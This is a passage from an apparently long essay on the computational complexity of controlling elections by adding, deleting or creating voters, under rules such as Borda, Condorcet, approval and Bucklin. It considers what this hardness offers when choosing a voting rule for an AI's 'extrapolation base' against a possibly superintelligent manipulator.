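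*Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules* (2016), by Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, gives a similar classification for deletion. Deleting a ballot changes the scores just as adding the reversed ballot would under the mirror-image rule, in which penalties for low places replace rewards for high ones. The easy cases for deletion are therefore 1- and 2-approval, t-veto for t up to 3, the first-and-last rule, and rules that penalize only the bottom two places.

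All of this assumes that the chair may add fewer than K voters. *Complexity of Conformant Election Manipulation* shows that under 3-approval the problem becomes NP-complete if the chair must add exactly K. If the pool contains too few voters who approve of c, the chair has to fill the remaining places with voters who each approve of three rivals. A fixed quota of new members could therefore make an attack harder to plan than an upper limit would.

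I would not make much of the exact thresholds when choosing a rule for an extrapolation base.

The difference between counting each member's top three options and counting their top four is too small to make one AI much safer than the other.

### Why stopping an option is usually easier

The chair can stop c under any scoring rule with the same method as under Condorcet voting, by picking one rival and closing the gap. Each voter changes the gap between c and a rival d by a fixed number of points, so the chair adds the voters who close it most. With 13 options under Borda's rule, an added voter who ranks d first and c last closes the gap by 12 points, so three such voters erase a 30-point lead. The method also works for range voting, where each voter changes the gap by the difference between their marks for d and c.

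Making c win by adding or deleting voters is hard under range voting because it is hard under approval voting, which is a special case. If every voter gives only the top mark or zero, the range winner is the approval winner, so a fast method for range voting would also solve the problem for approval voting. The problem is also hard under fallback voting, which gives the same winner as approval voting when a large number of registered voters approve of nobody. No option can then be approved by more than half the voters, so the one with the most approvals wins.

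Bucklin voting needs a new construction, but it can use the same pool of eight voters. Two registered voters rank the twelve rivals in their top twelve places and c last. Each pool voter ranks the three rivals in their set first, then nine filler options that no other pool voter ranks highly, then c in thirteenth place. The chair may add four voters, for a total of six, so an option needs four supporters for a majority.

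If the four sets form an exact cover, each rival has only three supporters after twelve stages, and c wins at stage thirteen with four. If two added voters support the same rival, that rival has four supporters by stage twelve and wins before c can. Adding fewer voters also fails, because it lowers the number needed for a majority, and a rival reaches that number first. A similar construction works for deleting voters.

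To keep candidate c from winning under Bucklin or fallback voting, the chair picks a rival and a stage at which that rival should catch up with c. Voters then differ only in whether they support the rival by that stage and whether they first support c before that stage, at that stage or later. This gives at most six kinds of voter, so the chair can try every combination of how many of each kind to add or delete in polynomial time.

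Choosing one rival helps the chair less when that rival's score depends on all the other candidates. Suppose w leads under maximin, and every voter in the pool prefers w's strongest opponent to w, so no newcomer can raise w's score. Option c is three points behind, with the same low score against each of the twelve rivals in the earlier example. A chair who wants to stop w may add four voters from the pool of eight. Since c's maximin score is its worst result, at least three of the four newcomers must prefer c in each of the twelve contests. At most one newcomer can then prefer any given rival to c, so the chair again needs an exact cover.

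Copeland's rule and Schulze's rule present a similar obstacle, because a rival's Copeland score depends on its contests with all the options and a Schulze chain can run through any of them. Condorcet voting also uses head-to-head contests, but the chair can block c by keeping it from winning just one. If an AI must always choose some option, and its designers worry mainly about someone blocking the best one, these results favour Copeland, maximin or Schulze, although none of these rules makes blocking impossible.

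### Weighted voters

An extrapolation base might give its members different weights, for example by counting some animals as a fraction of a person. In *Weighted Electoral Control*, Faliszewski and colleagues apply the limit K to the number of voters, whatever their weights.

With a fixed number of candidates, voter control under t-approval remains easy. The chair groups the useful voters by which candidates they approve of, and should take the heaviest in each group first. With five candidates and 2-approval, there are only four useful groups, one for each rival a voter could approve alongside c. The chair then has to decide how many voters to take from each group, and he can try every combination.

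Adding the heaviest voters first can fail under Borda's rule. Suppose one registered voter of weight 1 ranks b first, c second and a third. The pool holds two voters, of weights 1 and 2, who both rank a first, c second and b third. Adding the lighter voter produces a three-way tie at two points each, so c is among the winners. Adding the heavier voter puts a ahead of c, four points to three. Faliszewski and colleagues extend their Partition proof for Borda's rule to every scoring rule that gives some middle place fewer points than the first and more than the last. They also prove that weighted control is NP-hard, with as few as three candidates, for rules that elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

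Three candidates can be ranked in only six ways, and when voters are unweighted, the chair can treat those with the same ranking as interchangeable. Weights remove this shortcut, so having few options open to an AI would no longer guarantee that the control problem is easy.

Faliszewski and colleagues also compare control with manipulation, in which a group of voters with fixed weights choose their own rankings. Under Copeland's rule with three candidates and ties worth a full point, choosing the rankings is easy, while choosing voters from a fixed pool is hard. Under t-approval with t at least 2 and more than t candidates, choosing the rankings is hard and choosing the voters is easy. So a manipulator who creates new members and decides what they want doesn't always face an easier calculation than one who chooses from a fixed pool, if the new members' weights are fixed and all of them must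 vote.

### Voters who arrive in groups

A decision about who counts often admits or excludes a whole group at once. Kellerhals, Korenwein and colleagues (2017) study this under plurality voting in *On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections*. In their model, each voter brings a bundle of other voters, and the chair can choose only a limited number of bundles.

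Control can be hard even under plurality if voters are added in bundles. Suppose each of twelve rivals has two registered supporters and c has none. Each of the eight pool voters is replaced by a bundle of four people, one who supports c and one for each of the three rivals in the set. The chair may add four bundles, which gives c four votes. Every rival then has only three if the chosen sets form an exact cover. This makes control as hard under plurality as under approval voting, because a bundle can help several candidates at once even though each member supports only one.

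Kellerhals and colleagues find that constructive control remains hard even when the bundles do not overlap. Trying every choice of k bundles takes roughly nᵏ steps, and their result makes it unlikely that any method can keep k out of the exponent of n. Destructive control is easy in this case, because the chair can pick a rival, work out how much each bundle would help that rival against c, and take the best ones.

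Overlapping bundles make control harder because a person who belongs to two groups still has only one vote. A manipulator deciding whether to admit everyone in a country and whether to admit everyone who speaks a language could not simply add up the effects of the two decisions. Kellerhals and colleagues find the same kind of hardness for all four problems, even with two candidates and bundles of at most three voters. But when bundles are that small and membership is mutual, meaning that if one voter brings in another, the second also brings in the first, destructive control can be solved in polynomial time, while constructive control stays NP-hard.

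Maushagen and Rothe, in *Complexity of Control by Partition of Voters and of Voter Groups*, consider a chair who cannot add or delete voters but can divide fixed groups of them between two preliminary elections, whose winners go on to a final. They prove that constructive and destructive control are both NP-hard for every pure scoring rule that does not give all places the same points.

### Adding and deleting in one attack

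A manipulator who could admit new members and remove old ones would presumably do both. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* lets the chair combine adding and deleting voters, adding and deleting candidates, and bribery. The chair may have a separate limit for each action or one shared limit. If he can solve the problem quickly with separate limits, he can also do so with a shared limit, by trying every way of dividing it among the actions.

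In the plurality election with 162 voters, where d has 47 first choices, e has 45 and c has 40, the chair needed eight additions or 14 deletions to make c win. If the pool contains only six people who rank c first, additions alone fail, but the chair can still succeed with eight actions by adding all six and deleting two of d's supporters. c then has 46 first choices, and d and e have 45 each.

Faliszewski and colleagues show that for several rules, combining easy attacks is also easy. They also give an example of a rule for which the combination is hard although each attack alone is easy. That hardness offers little protection, because the chair can still use one kind of attack alone. A designer who tests a rule against additions and deletions separately may overestimate how many changes the chair needs, since combining the two may take fewer.

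### Agendas, parliaments and relations between attacks

An AI might compare options one after another instead of scoring them all together. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, studies two parliamentary procedures that do this. Under the amendment procedure, the first two options on an agenda face each other, the winner faces the third, and so on. Under the successive procedure, the first option wins if more than half the voters prefer it to all the options after it. Otherwise it drops out and the next option gets the same test.

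How hard it is to elect c depends on c's place on the agenda. When c comes first, the amendment procedure requires it to beat every other option in turn, so the chair faces the same hard problem as under Condorcet voting. The successive procedure requires c to get more than half of the first choices, so the chair can solve the problem by counting. When c comes last, Yang finds that electing it by deleting voters is hard under both procedures.

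The chair can also change the outcome by reordering the agenda. In one of Yang's examples, three voters rank four options b > d > c > a, c > a > b > d, and a > d > b > c. Under the amendment procedure, the agenda a, b, c, d elects d, the agenda d, c, b, a elects a, and the agenda b, a, d, c elects c. A manipulator who could reorder the agenda might not need to change the membership.

Some aggregation methods divide influence instead of choosing a single winner. In *Coalition Tactics*, Barr, Hartman and colleagues (2026) model a parliament in which parties that pass a threshold receive influence in proportion to their votes. The chair wants a coalition of parties to reach a target share, and may also want one party to have a certain share within the coalition. They give polynomial-time algorithms for adding and deleting voters. Bribery is also easy when each voter has their own fixed price,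 while adding and deleting parties either cannot help the chair or is computationally hard.

Under proportional influence, no party wins everything by coming first, but a threshold can still make a few voters matter a great deal. In an example from Barr and colleagues, 75 people vote and the threshold is 15%. Two parties in the coalition have 20 and 10 votes, and two opposing parties have 25 and 20. The party with 10 votes misses the threshold, so the coalition has 20 of the 65 votes that count, or 31%. If the chair adds two supporters of that party, it has 12 of 77 votes and passes the threshold. The coalition then has 32 of the 77, or 42%.

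In *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems*, Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues (2026) ask when two types of attack are the same problem. Researchers usually count 44 standard types, which differ in the chair's action, the chair's goal and the treatment of ties. Two types collapse if, for every election, the chair can succeed with both or with neither, and separate otherwise. Chavrimootoo and colleagues derive general conditions for collapse and separation. They apply these conditions to seven voting rules, along with computer searches for counterexamples, and find 64 new collapses and 1,901 new separations.

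They also prove that a constructive type and a destructive type separate under every voting rule, provided the two take the same inputs. For voter control, the proof needs only one candidate, one voter and a chair who may change nothing. The constructive chair succeeds if the candidate wins and the destructive chair succeeds otherwise, so the two problems have different answers. Separation does not mean that one problem is harder, since both are easy under plurality. But when two types collapse, a designer can apply a result about one attack to the other without a new proof.

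### What "resistant" claims

*Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types* describes something of a race among researchers to find voting rules that resist as many types of control as possible. For example, *Sincere-Strategy Preference-Based Approval Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control* (2008) reports that a variant of approval voting resists every standard type of constructive control. Counting the types a rule resists can make it look safer than it is, because control is still possible under a resistant rule and only has to be hard for the chair in the worst cases.

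Resistance also isn't directly related to how many voters the chair needs. In the five-voter election, one newcomer made A the sole winner under Borda's rule, which is resistant, but no single newcomer could make B the sole winner under plurality, which is vulnerable.

Under approval voting and t-approval, control by adding voters is easy to compute if the chair can add as many as he likes. He adds everyone in the pool who approves of c, since each of them gives c a point and gives no rival more than one. If c still doesn't win, no other selection would have worked. The problem is hard only when the number of additions is limited, so a manipulator who could qualify a whole population at once would face no computational obstacle.

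## Why hard control problems are often solved in practice

The proofs of resistance use elections constructed with a separate candidate for every element of a puzzle, preferences that follow no pattern, and a limit on added or deleted voters that leaves the chair none to spare. An election without these features can be easy to control, even under a resistant rule.

### Few options

Suppose an AI has to choose among four options, c, x, y and z, under Condorcet voting, and the chair wants c to win. There are 4! = 24 ways to rank four options, and two people in the pool with the same ranking are interchangeable. The chair therefore only has to decide how many people to add from each of 24 groups, instead of deciding about each person separately.

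Let p₁ to p₂₄ be the number of people in the pool with each ranking, and a₁ to a₂₄ the numbers that the chair adds. Let L(x) be c's current lead over x in votes, which is negative if c is behind, and define L(y) and L(z) in the same way. The chair needs whole numbers that meet these conditions:

- 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ pᵢ for each of the 24 rankings;
- a₁ + a₂ + … + a₂₄ ≤ K;
- L(x) + (the sum of aᵢ over the 12 rankings with c above x) − (the sum of aᵢ over the 12 rankings with x above c) ≥ 1;
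- the same condition for y, and again for z.

Linear conditions on whole numbers like these form an integer program. For deletion, the pᵢ count registered voters instead, and the two sums swap signs.

The program has 24 unknowns whether a thousand people vote or eight billion. Each unknown takes at most K + 1 values, so there are at most (K + 1)²⁴ combinations to try. Because the exponent is fixed, the problem is polynomial in K for four options. But trying every combination is useless in practice, since a limit of a million gives about 10¹⁴⁴ of them. In 1983, Hendrik Lenstra proved a much better result, that for any fixed number of unknowns, an algorithm can solve an integer program in time polynomial in the number of digits needed to write it down. Going from eight thousand voters to eight billion adds only six digits to each count.

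Condorcet voting doesn't even need 24 unknowns, because all that matters about a voter is which rivals they rank above c, and three rivals give only eight possibilities. Suppose c trails x by 4 million votes and y by 2 million, and leads z by 1 million. Everyone in the pool ranks exactly one rival above c. If the chair adds X people who put only x above c, Y who put only y above c, and Z who put only z above c, he needs

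- −4,000,000 − X + Y + Z ≥ 1;
- −2,000,000 + X − Y + Z ≥ 1;
- 1,000,000 + X + Y − Z ≥ 1.

Adding the first two conditions gives Z ≥ 3,000,001. The other two pairs give Y ≥ 1,500,001 and X ≥ 500,001. These three minimum values satisfy all the conditions, so the smallest successful attack adds 5,000,003 people. Finding it takes a few lines of arithmetic, although control under Condorcet voting is NP-complete.

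Copeland's rule takes more work. Four options have six head-to-head contests, and each can end in a win, a loss or a tie, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible patterns of results. Each pattern determines the Copeland scores, so the chair can keep only the patterns in which c wins outright and solve one integer program for each.

The number of rankings grows quickly with the number of options, reaching about 3.6 million for ten, and Lenstra's method slows down steeply as unknowns are added. But Condorcet voting with ten options needs only 2⁹ = 512 kinds of voter. The method also assumes that all votes count equally.

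### Few added voters

A small limit K may not help the chair in the same way. Theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in at most f(k) · nᶜ steps, where k is the quantity expected to be small, n is the size of the input, f is any function of k, and the exponent c does not depend on k. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, a method that takes 2ᵏ · n steps needs about a million, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs 10³⁰. But Bui and colleagues point out that even a fixed-parameter tractable running time, such as 2ᵏ · n³, may be impractical once k reaches 100.

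Under fallback voting, a small limit does not seem to be enough to make control tractable. Erdélyi and Fellows (2010), in *Parameterized Control Complexity in Fallback Voting*, start from Dominating Set. An example is the problem of deciding whether fire stations can be placed in k villages so that every village has a station or borders a village that does. For 1,000 villages and ten stations, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ choices. Dominating Set is complete for a class called W[2], and theorists believe that no W[2]-complete problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

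The election has one option for each village, plus c and a rival x. The k − 1 registered voters approve only of x. The pool has one voter for each village, who approves of c and of every village except their own and its neighbours. Each pool voter ranks c last among the options they approve of. The chair may add k voters.

If he adds fewer than k voters, x has at least as many approvals as c. If he adds exactly k, there are 2k − 1 voters, so a majority is k approvals, which c has. But any village that all k newcomers approve of also has k approvals, and it reaches them at an earlier stage because the newcomers rank c last. So c wins only if, for each village, at least one newcomer does not approve of it. That means the newcomers' home villages must be a valid set of sites for the fire stations.

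Erdélyi and Fellows prove the same kind of hardness for deleting voters. They leave open what happens when the number of candidates is also small, a case that integer programs can solve. With four options, a fallback voter can cast 65 different ballots (including one that approves of nobody). For each of the four stages at which c might win, one program requires that c has a majority and more support than any rival, and that nobody had a majority one stage earlier. These requirements are all linear. A fifth program covers a win by total approvals. The chair therefore must solve five programs with 65 unknowns each, and the size of K hardly matters.

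### Preferences along a line

Control also becomes easier when everyone's preferences follow a common pattern. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that, on either side of their favourite, each voter prefers closer options to more distant ones. Suppose options 1 to 5 are tax rates from low to high. The ranking 3 > 4 > 2 > 1 > 5 is single-peaked, but 3 > 1 > 2 > 4 > 5 is not, because option 2 lies between 1 and 3 and ranks below both. Of the 120 rankings of five options, only 16 are single-peaked on a given line. The economist Duncan Black introduced the idea in 1948, and it became a standard model of voters in political science.

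In *The Shield that Never Was*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009) show that many control problems that are hard in general can be solved in polynomial time when preferences are single-peaked. They argue that such electorates never had the protection that the hardness results seemed to offer.

Under Condorcet voting, the chair has to consider only two contests, c against each of its immediate neighbours, however many options there are. A voter whose favourite lies to the left of c prefers c's left-hand neighbour to c. Every other voter prefers c to everything on its left. So if c beats its left-hand neighbour, it also beats everything further left, and the same is true on the right.

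Suppose 60 of 100 voters have favourites to the left of c, 10 favour c, and 30 have favourites to the right. Then c loses to its left-hand neighbour by 60 votes to 40. The chair can reverse this result by adding any 21 voters whose favourite is c or lies to its right.

The exact cover proof fails for such an electorate because the puzzle needs eight different trios of rivals, each ranked above c by a voter in the pool. On a line, a voter can rank exactly three rivals above c only if they are the three immediately to its left or the three immediately to its right, so only two trios are possible.

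When an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite is always the Condorcet winner. With an even number, ties complicate matters. Copeland, maximin and Schulze all elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, so these three rules, which resist every kind of voter control in general, reduce to the same counting problem. *Reinstating Combinatorial Protections for Manipulation and Bribery* (2015) credits Felix Brandt and co-authors with using this property to solve bribery problems with weighted voters for a family of rules at once.

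Approval voting needs a different argument. Single-peaked approval means that each voter approves of an unbroken stretch of the line. The chair adds people who approve of c, and to beat each rival that is level with c or ahead, he needs enough newcomers who do not approve of that rival. If we cut the line at c and join its two far ends, the rivals that a newcomer does not approve of form one unbroken block. The chair can then go along this new line from one end to the other. Whenever he reaches a rival for which he needs more such newcomers, he adds the remaining one whose block includes that rival and extends furthest ahead. This gives the smallest set of newcomers that makes c win.

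Restricting voters' preferences does not make control easy under every voting rule. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey, cites a 2017 proof by Yang that control by deleting voters stays hard under Borda's rule when preferences are single-peaked. The problem becomes easy for single-caved preferences, where each voter has a least favourite point on the line and likes options better the further they are from it.

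Adding voters in bundles can also make control hard again. According to *Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (2014), adding single-peaked voters one at a time is easy under both plurality and Condorcet voting, but adding them in bundles is hard under both, even with the number of bundles as the parameter. Adding bundles is easy again if preferences are single-crossing, meaning the voters can stand in a line so that, for any two options, everyone who prefers one stands to the left of everyone who prefers the other.

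A referee asked Faliszewski and colleagues why a single-peaked electorate should not elect the median voter's favourite, since in many settings nobody can then gain by misreporting their preferences. They replied that elections usually have to keep their existing rule, and that honest voting does not protect a rule against control. The example with 100 voters illustrates the second point, because the median voter is to the left of c until 21 newcomers move the median to c or beyond.

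Preferences over an AI's options probably would not be single-peaked. Faliszewski and colleagues call the model extreme and note that it usually fails when an issue has several dimensions, and options for the future of humanity differ in many ways. Preferences may still be single-peaked for a narrower choice, such as how quickly to introduce some change. A manipulator could check, because polynomial-time algorithms can find a suitable line or show that none exists.

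### Voters who break the pattern

Even in a society focused on one issue, a few mavericks may judge the options by something else. *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2011) is about such cases.

Under approval voting, a few mavericks add little work for the chair. Those already registered add none, because the method above uses only the registered voters' totals. If ten people in the pool are mavericks, the chair can try all 1,024 ways of choosing which of them to add, update the totals each time, and use the same method for the rest of the pool. Each extra maverick at most doubles the work, so the chair could still manage 20 but not 100.

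A small change to the ballots can affect a problem's difficulty more than a few unusual voters do. *Reinstating Combinatorial Protections* considers single-peaked voters who may leave their lower choices unranked. Under Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the lowest Borda score, bribing weighted voters is then NP-complete with only three candidates, although it is easy when everyone ranks all three. This result concerns bribery rather than control, but it shows that a fast algorithm can depend on complete rankings, and an extrapolated volition might well leave some options unranked.

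### Experiments with fallback and Bucklin voting

Rothe and Schend (2018), in *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*, tested how often a simple search succeeds on hard control problems. They generated 500 elections at each of 36 sizes, combining 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 voters with the same range of candidate numbers. The chair could add or delete up to a third of the number of registered voters. When adding voters, the chair drew from a pool as large as the electorate. The search ran on an ordinary desktop computer and stopped after ten minutes.

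The experiments generated votes in two ways. Under "impartial culture", every ranking is equally likely and voters are independent. Under "two mainstreams", the program draws two ballots at random, and each voter then casts the first, the second or a new random ballot, each with probability one third. For fallback voting, the program also chose at random how many candidates each voter approved of.

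The search begins with a few quick tests for hopeless cases, such as a rival who is bound to reach a majority before c does. It then sorts the voters by how much they favour c and tries the most promising selections first. Adding up the counts for all 36 sizes under fallback voting gives these results:

| Control | Votes | Successful control found | Shown impossible | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
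| Adding voters | Impartial culture | 48% | 39% | 13% |
| Adding voters | Two mainstreams | 14% | 73% | 13% |
| Deleting voters | Impartial culture | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| Deleting voters | Two mainstreams | 14% | 74% | 12% |

Bucklin voting gave similar figures. For deletion, the search found a successful attack in 50% of elections under impartial culture, ruled one out in 38% and timed out in 11%. Under two mainstreams the figures were 14%, 79% and 7%. For adding voters, the search timed out in 11% of elections under impartial culture and 6% under two mainstreams.

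The averages obscure how strongly the chair's success depends on the number of voters. Under fallback voting with four candidates and impartial culture, the chair could succeed by adding voters in 100 of the 500 elections with four voters, and in at least 492 of the 500 with 128 voters. The generous limit on added voters probably explains much of this difference. When 128 people vote at random, the gap between two candidates is typically around eleven votes, and the chair is allowed to add up to 42 voters.

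The quick tests must have identified most of the impossible cases in the larger elections, because there are about 10³⁴ ways to choose 42 voters from 128, too many for the search to have ruled out one by one. Under two mainstreams, if both main ballots place c near the bottom, c may have too little support for any attack to work, and this is often easy to detect.

The timeouts don't show that those elections were hard, either. With 128 voters, four candidates and two mainstreams, the search for voters to add under fallback voting timed out in 143 of 500 elections. Each of these 143 cases reduces to the five integer programs with 65 unknowns described above, and solving those would be a far better method than trying one selection after another.

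Adding and deleting voters under plurality are already easy problems, so Rothe and Schend did not test them. They did test splitting a plurality electorate into two preliminary elections, with tied winners going through to the final. This made c win in at most 54% of elections of any one size under impartial culture, and in at most 13% under two mainstreams. The corresponding maximums for stopping c were 100% and 59%. Adding candidates was much harder for the search, which timed out in about half of the constructive cases under fallback and Bucklin voting.

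Some researchers suggest that the elections in hardness proofs have a complicated structure that rarely arises at random. They also found no sign of the sharp jump in difficulty that occurs in some other NP-hard problems when the proportions of the input reach a critical value.

### Settling for more voters than necessary

A chair who can't find the smallest successful set of voters may accept a somewhat larger one. Bui and colleagues determine when a polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find such a set under plurality, approval and Condorcet voting.

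To make c win under approval voting, the chair has to overcome each rival d that is tied with c or ahead. For each d, he needs new voters who approve of c but not of d, numbering one more than d's current lead. This is a covering problem, and a natural method is to keep adding the voter who helps against the most rivals that c does not yet beat.

The greedy method can add more voters than it needs to. Suppose six rivals are tied with c and three people in the pool approve of c. The first approves of rivals 4, 5 and 6 but not 1, 2 and 3. The second approves of 1, 2 and 3 but not 4, 5 and 6. The third approves of 3 and 6 but not 1, 2, 4 and 5. Adding the first two people is enough to make c win. The greedy method starts with the third, who puts c ahead of four rivals, and then has to add the other two to put c ahead of 3 and 6.

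Bui and colleagues prove that a chair who adds or deletes voters can always stay within some factor of the minimum number needed, and that this factor grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. For unweighted voters and r rivals, the standard bound for the greedy method is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/r, which is about 1.8 for three rivals, 3.1 for twelve and 5.2 for a hundred. With three rivals, if a million additions are enough, the greedy method uses at most about 1.83 million. Bui and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm.

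Condorcet voting offers no such guarantee. In the earlier election with twelve rivals, a chair with no limit on additions could add all eight people in the pool. Bui and colleagues prevent this by adding one more candidate, e. For twelve elements, their election has five registered voters, all of whom prefer c to e. Three of them rank the twelve rivals above c, and two rank c first. Each pool voter ranks the three rivals in that voter's set first, then e, then c, then the other nine rivals.

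Each added voter therefore cuts c's lead over e by one vote, and a fifth would bring them level. The chair can add at most four voters, even though no limit has been set, and c beats all twelve rivals only if the added voters' sets form an exact cover. Finding a successful set of voters of any size is therefore as hard as solving the exact cover puzzle. An approximation algorithm would have to find such a set whenever one exists, so none can run in polynomial time unless P = NP.

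The same result holds for deleting voters, though the proof uses a different construction. This is more surprising, because the task seems easy for a chair who may delete as many voters as he likes. If even one voter ranks c first, he can delete everyone else so that c wins. The construction rules this out by including no voter who ranks c first.

### How much protection is left

Someone who wants to rely on hardness can cite these results for Condorcet voting and the fact that Rothe and Schend's success rates depend on how they generated the votes. Success was less than a third as common under the two mainstreams model as under the impartial culture model, and extrapolated preferences may not resemble the votes from either.

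Both points are correct, but the first covers fewer cases than it seems to. With four options, the integer program finds the exact minimum. With more options, the hardness proofs still apply only when the pool has too few people who rank c first. If c's worst deficit is D votes, the chair needs at least D + 1 newcomers, because each one reduces that deficit by at most one vote. Any D + 1 people who rank c first are enough, so a chair with that many in the pool can find the smallest attack by counting.

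An AI might have a long list of options, which would make the integer program large. But if the chair can add at most K voters, he can ignore every rival that c leads by more than K. If that leaves only five rivals out of a hundred options, the program for Condorcet voting needs just 2⁵ = 32 kinds of voter. The difficult case is when c has many close rivals. If many of these are slight variations on what the chair wants, he can try each as his target, and only one of the resulting problems has to be easy.

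Results on random votes can't show that control of an extrapolation base would be easy, because extrapolated preferences may be distributed differently, but nobody has shown that those preferences would produce hard cases either. Cryptographers also face a gap between worst cases and typical ones, and they deal with it by generating hard instances themselves, for example by multiplying two large random primes. The designer of an extrapolation base can choose the voting rule, but the members' preferences determine which instance of the problem a manipulator has to solve.

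## What hardness is worth against a superintelligent manipulator

A superintelligent manipulator might design much better algorithms than people can and run them on much more hardware. But if P and NP differ, even a superintelligence can't find a polynomial-time algorithm that solves every instance of an NP-hard control problem, because none exists. Its intelligence could matter a great deal if P and NP turn out to be equal, since it might be the first to discover the fast algorithm.

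### Better algorithms, faster machines and quantum search

Even if P and NP differ, a better algorithm could still help enormously. The difference would rule out a polynomial-time algorithm, but not, by itself, one that takes 1.01ⁿ steps. For n = 1,000, that is about 21,000 steps, while 2ⁿ has 302 digits.

Extra hardware helps much less. Aaronson (2005), in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, points out that one processor can do anything 10²⁰ processors can, given 10²⁰ times as long. If a chair tries every subset of the pool, each extra person doubles the work, so 10²⁰ processors let him handle only 66 more people.

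A quantum computer can hold a combination of all possible selections of voters, each with a number called an amplitude. Measuring the computer's state reveals only one selection, and the chance of seeing any particular one is the square of its amplitude. If one of a million possible selections works, its amplitude starts at 1/1,000, which gives it a one-in-a-million chance. Each step of Grover's search algorithm raises that amplitude by about 2/1,000 at first, and after about 785 steps a measurement will almost certainly reveal the selection that works.

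A quantum search through N possibilities takes about √N steps. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved in 1994 that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better on a list without structure. For the pool of 100 people from which the chair may add up to ten, quantum search would cut 19 trillion checks to about 3.5 million steps. For a pool of 1,000 from which the chair must choose 100, it would still need about 10⁷⁰ steps.

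This limit applies only to algorithms that ignore the structure of the problem, and control problems have plenty of structure. Aaronson describes a quantum method, the adiabatic algorithm, that Edward Farhi and co-authors tried on random Exact Cover puzzles, a family that includes the puzzles in the Condorcet proofs. The running time appeared to be polynomial, but the puzzles had at most about 20 variables. Other researchers later constructed instances of another NP-complete problem on which a standard version of the algorithm takes exponential time. Most theorists expect that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems quickly, but nobody has proved it.

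Some physicists go further and use this expectation to judge physical theories. *Semiclassical Gravity Efficiently Solves NP-Complete Problems* (2026) states the thesis that no physical procedure can decide an NP-complete problem in polynomially many steps. The paper argues that semiclassical gravity, which combines quantum matter with a classical spacetime, would allow such a procedure. Anyone who accepts the thesis should therefore doubt the theory.

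### Hard on average

NP-hardness probably limits a superintelligence, but only in the worst case. Hard instances may or may not also be common, or easy to generate, as cryptography requires. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five possible worlds with different answers, and no proof has ruled any of them out.

| World | What is true in it | What follows for voter control |
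|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something with the same practical effect | Control is easy whenever the winner is quick to compute |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case, but easy on average for instances from any efficient process | Control is usually easy, and hard elections are hard to find |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but every function that is easy to compute is also easy to reverse | A designer could generate elections that are hard to control |
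| Minicrypt | Some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but public-key cryptography is impossible | As in Pessiland |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | As in Pessiland |

Pessiland is useless to cryptographers because they need hard problems whose answers the legitimate user already knows. Someone protecting an election doesn't need to know how to control it, so Pessiland would be good enough for them.

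However, even in Cryptomania, the designer doesn't get to generate the election. Impagliazzo remarks that hard instances in Heuristica are themselves intractable to find, so they presumably won't arise in real life. The history that shaped human preferences presumably didn't produce them either. A designer could make control harder by choosing members whose preferences are hard to compute with, but he would then be using the power to choose the electorate that he wants to keep from everyone else.

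Complexity theory gives some assurance that hard cases are numerous. *Control in the Presence of Manipulators* (Fitzsimmons, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2013) cites a result about fast deterministic heuristics for NP-hard problems. If the number of errors made by even one such heuristic grew more slowly than exponentially with input length, a hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse, which Aaronson considers almost as implausible as P = NP. But the number of possible inputs also grows exponentially, so the errors can still be rare. A heuristic that failed on 2⁵⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-bit inputs would fail on fewer than one in 10¹⁵⁰.

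### Created voters

Hardness matters only if the manipulator has to solve the hard problem. A manipulator who can create minds and decide what they will want doesn't have to choose voters from the fixed pool that the hardness proofs rely on.

The manipulator's problem is then coalitional manipulation, in which a group of voters coordinate their rankings to elect c. Theorists usually assume that these voters lie about their preferences, but created voters would sincerely hold the preferences they were made with.

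In the election with twelve rivals, the manipulator could make c win by creating two voters who rank c first, instead of adding the four whose sets formed an exact cover. In any Condorcet election, c wins once the number of created voters who rank c first exceeds c's largest head-to-head deficit.

Approval voting works the same way if each created voter approves only of c. Under 1-veto, a created voter can help c only against the rival they veto. If three rivals lead c by 4, 2 and 0 points, the manipulator needs 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 voters. In *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem*, Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009) give the formula behind this sum and point out that it makes the problem trivial.

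For other rules, finding the smallest number of voters to create can still be hard. The single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, and Bartholdi and Orlin showed that choosing even one manipulator's ranking under it is NP-hard. But if the base has N members, creating N + 1 voters who rank c first gives c a majority of first choices, which is enough to elect c under the single transferable vote, Condorcet, Copeland, maximin, Schulze and Bucklin voting.

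Borda's rule doesn't always elect a majority's first choice, but creating 2N voters is always enough to make c win. The manipulator creates them in N pairs who rank c first and put the rivals in opposite orders. With m options, each pair gains c m points on every rival, for a total of Nm, and c started at most N(m − 1) points behind. So under all these rules, the hard part for a manipulator with enough resources is using as few voters as possible.

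None of this helps a manipulator that can only delete members. It has to choose from the existing members, so the hardness results for deletion still apply, with the weaknesses described in the previous section.

### Borda's rule and the greedy algorithm

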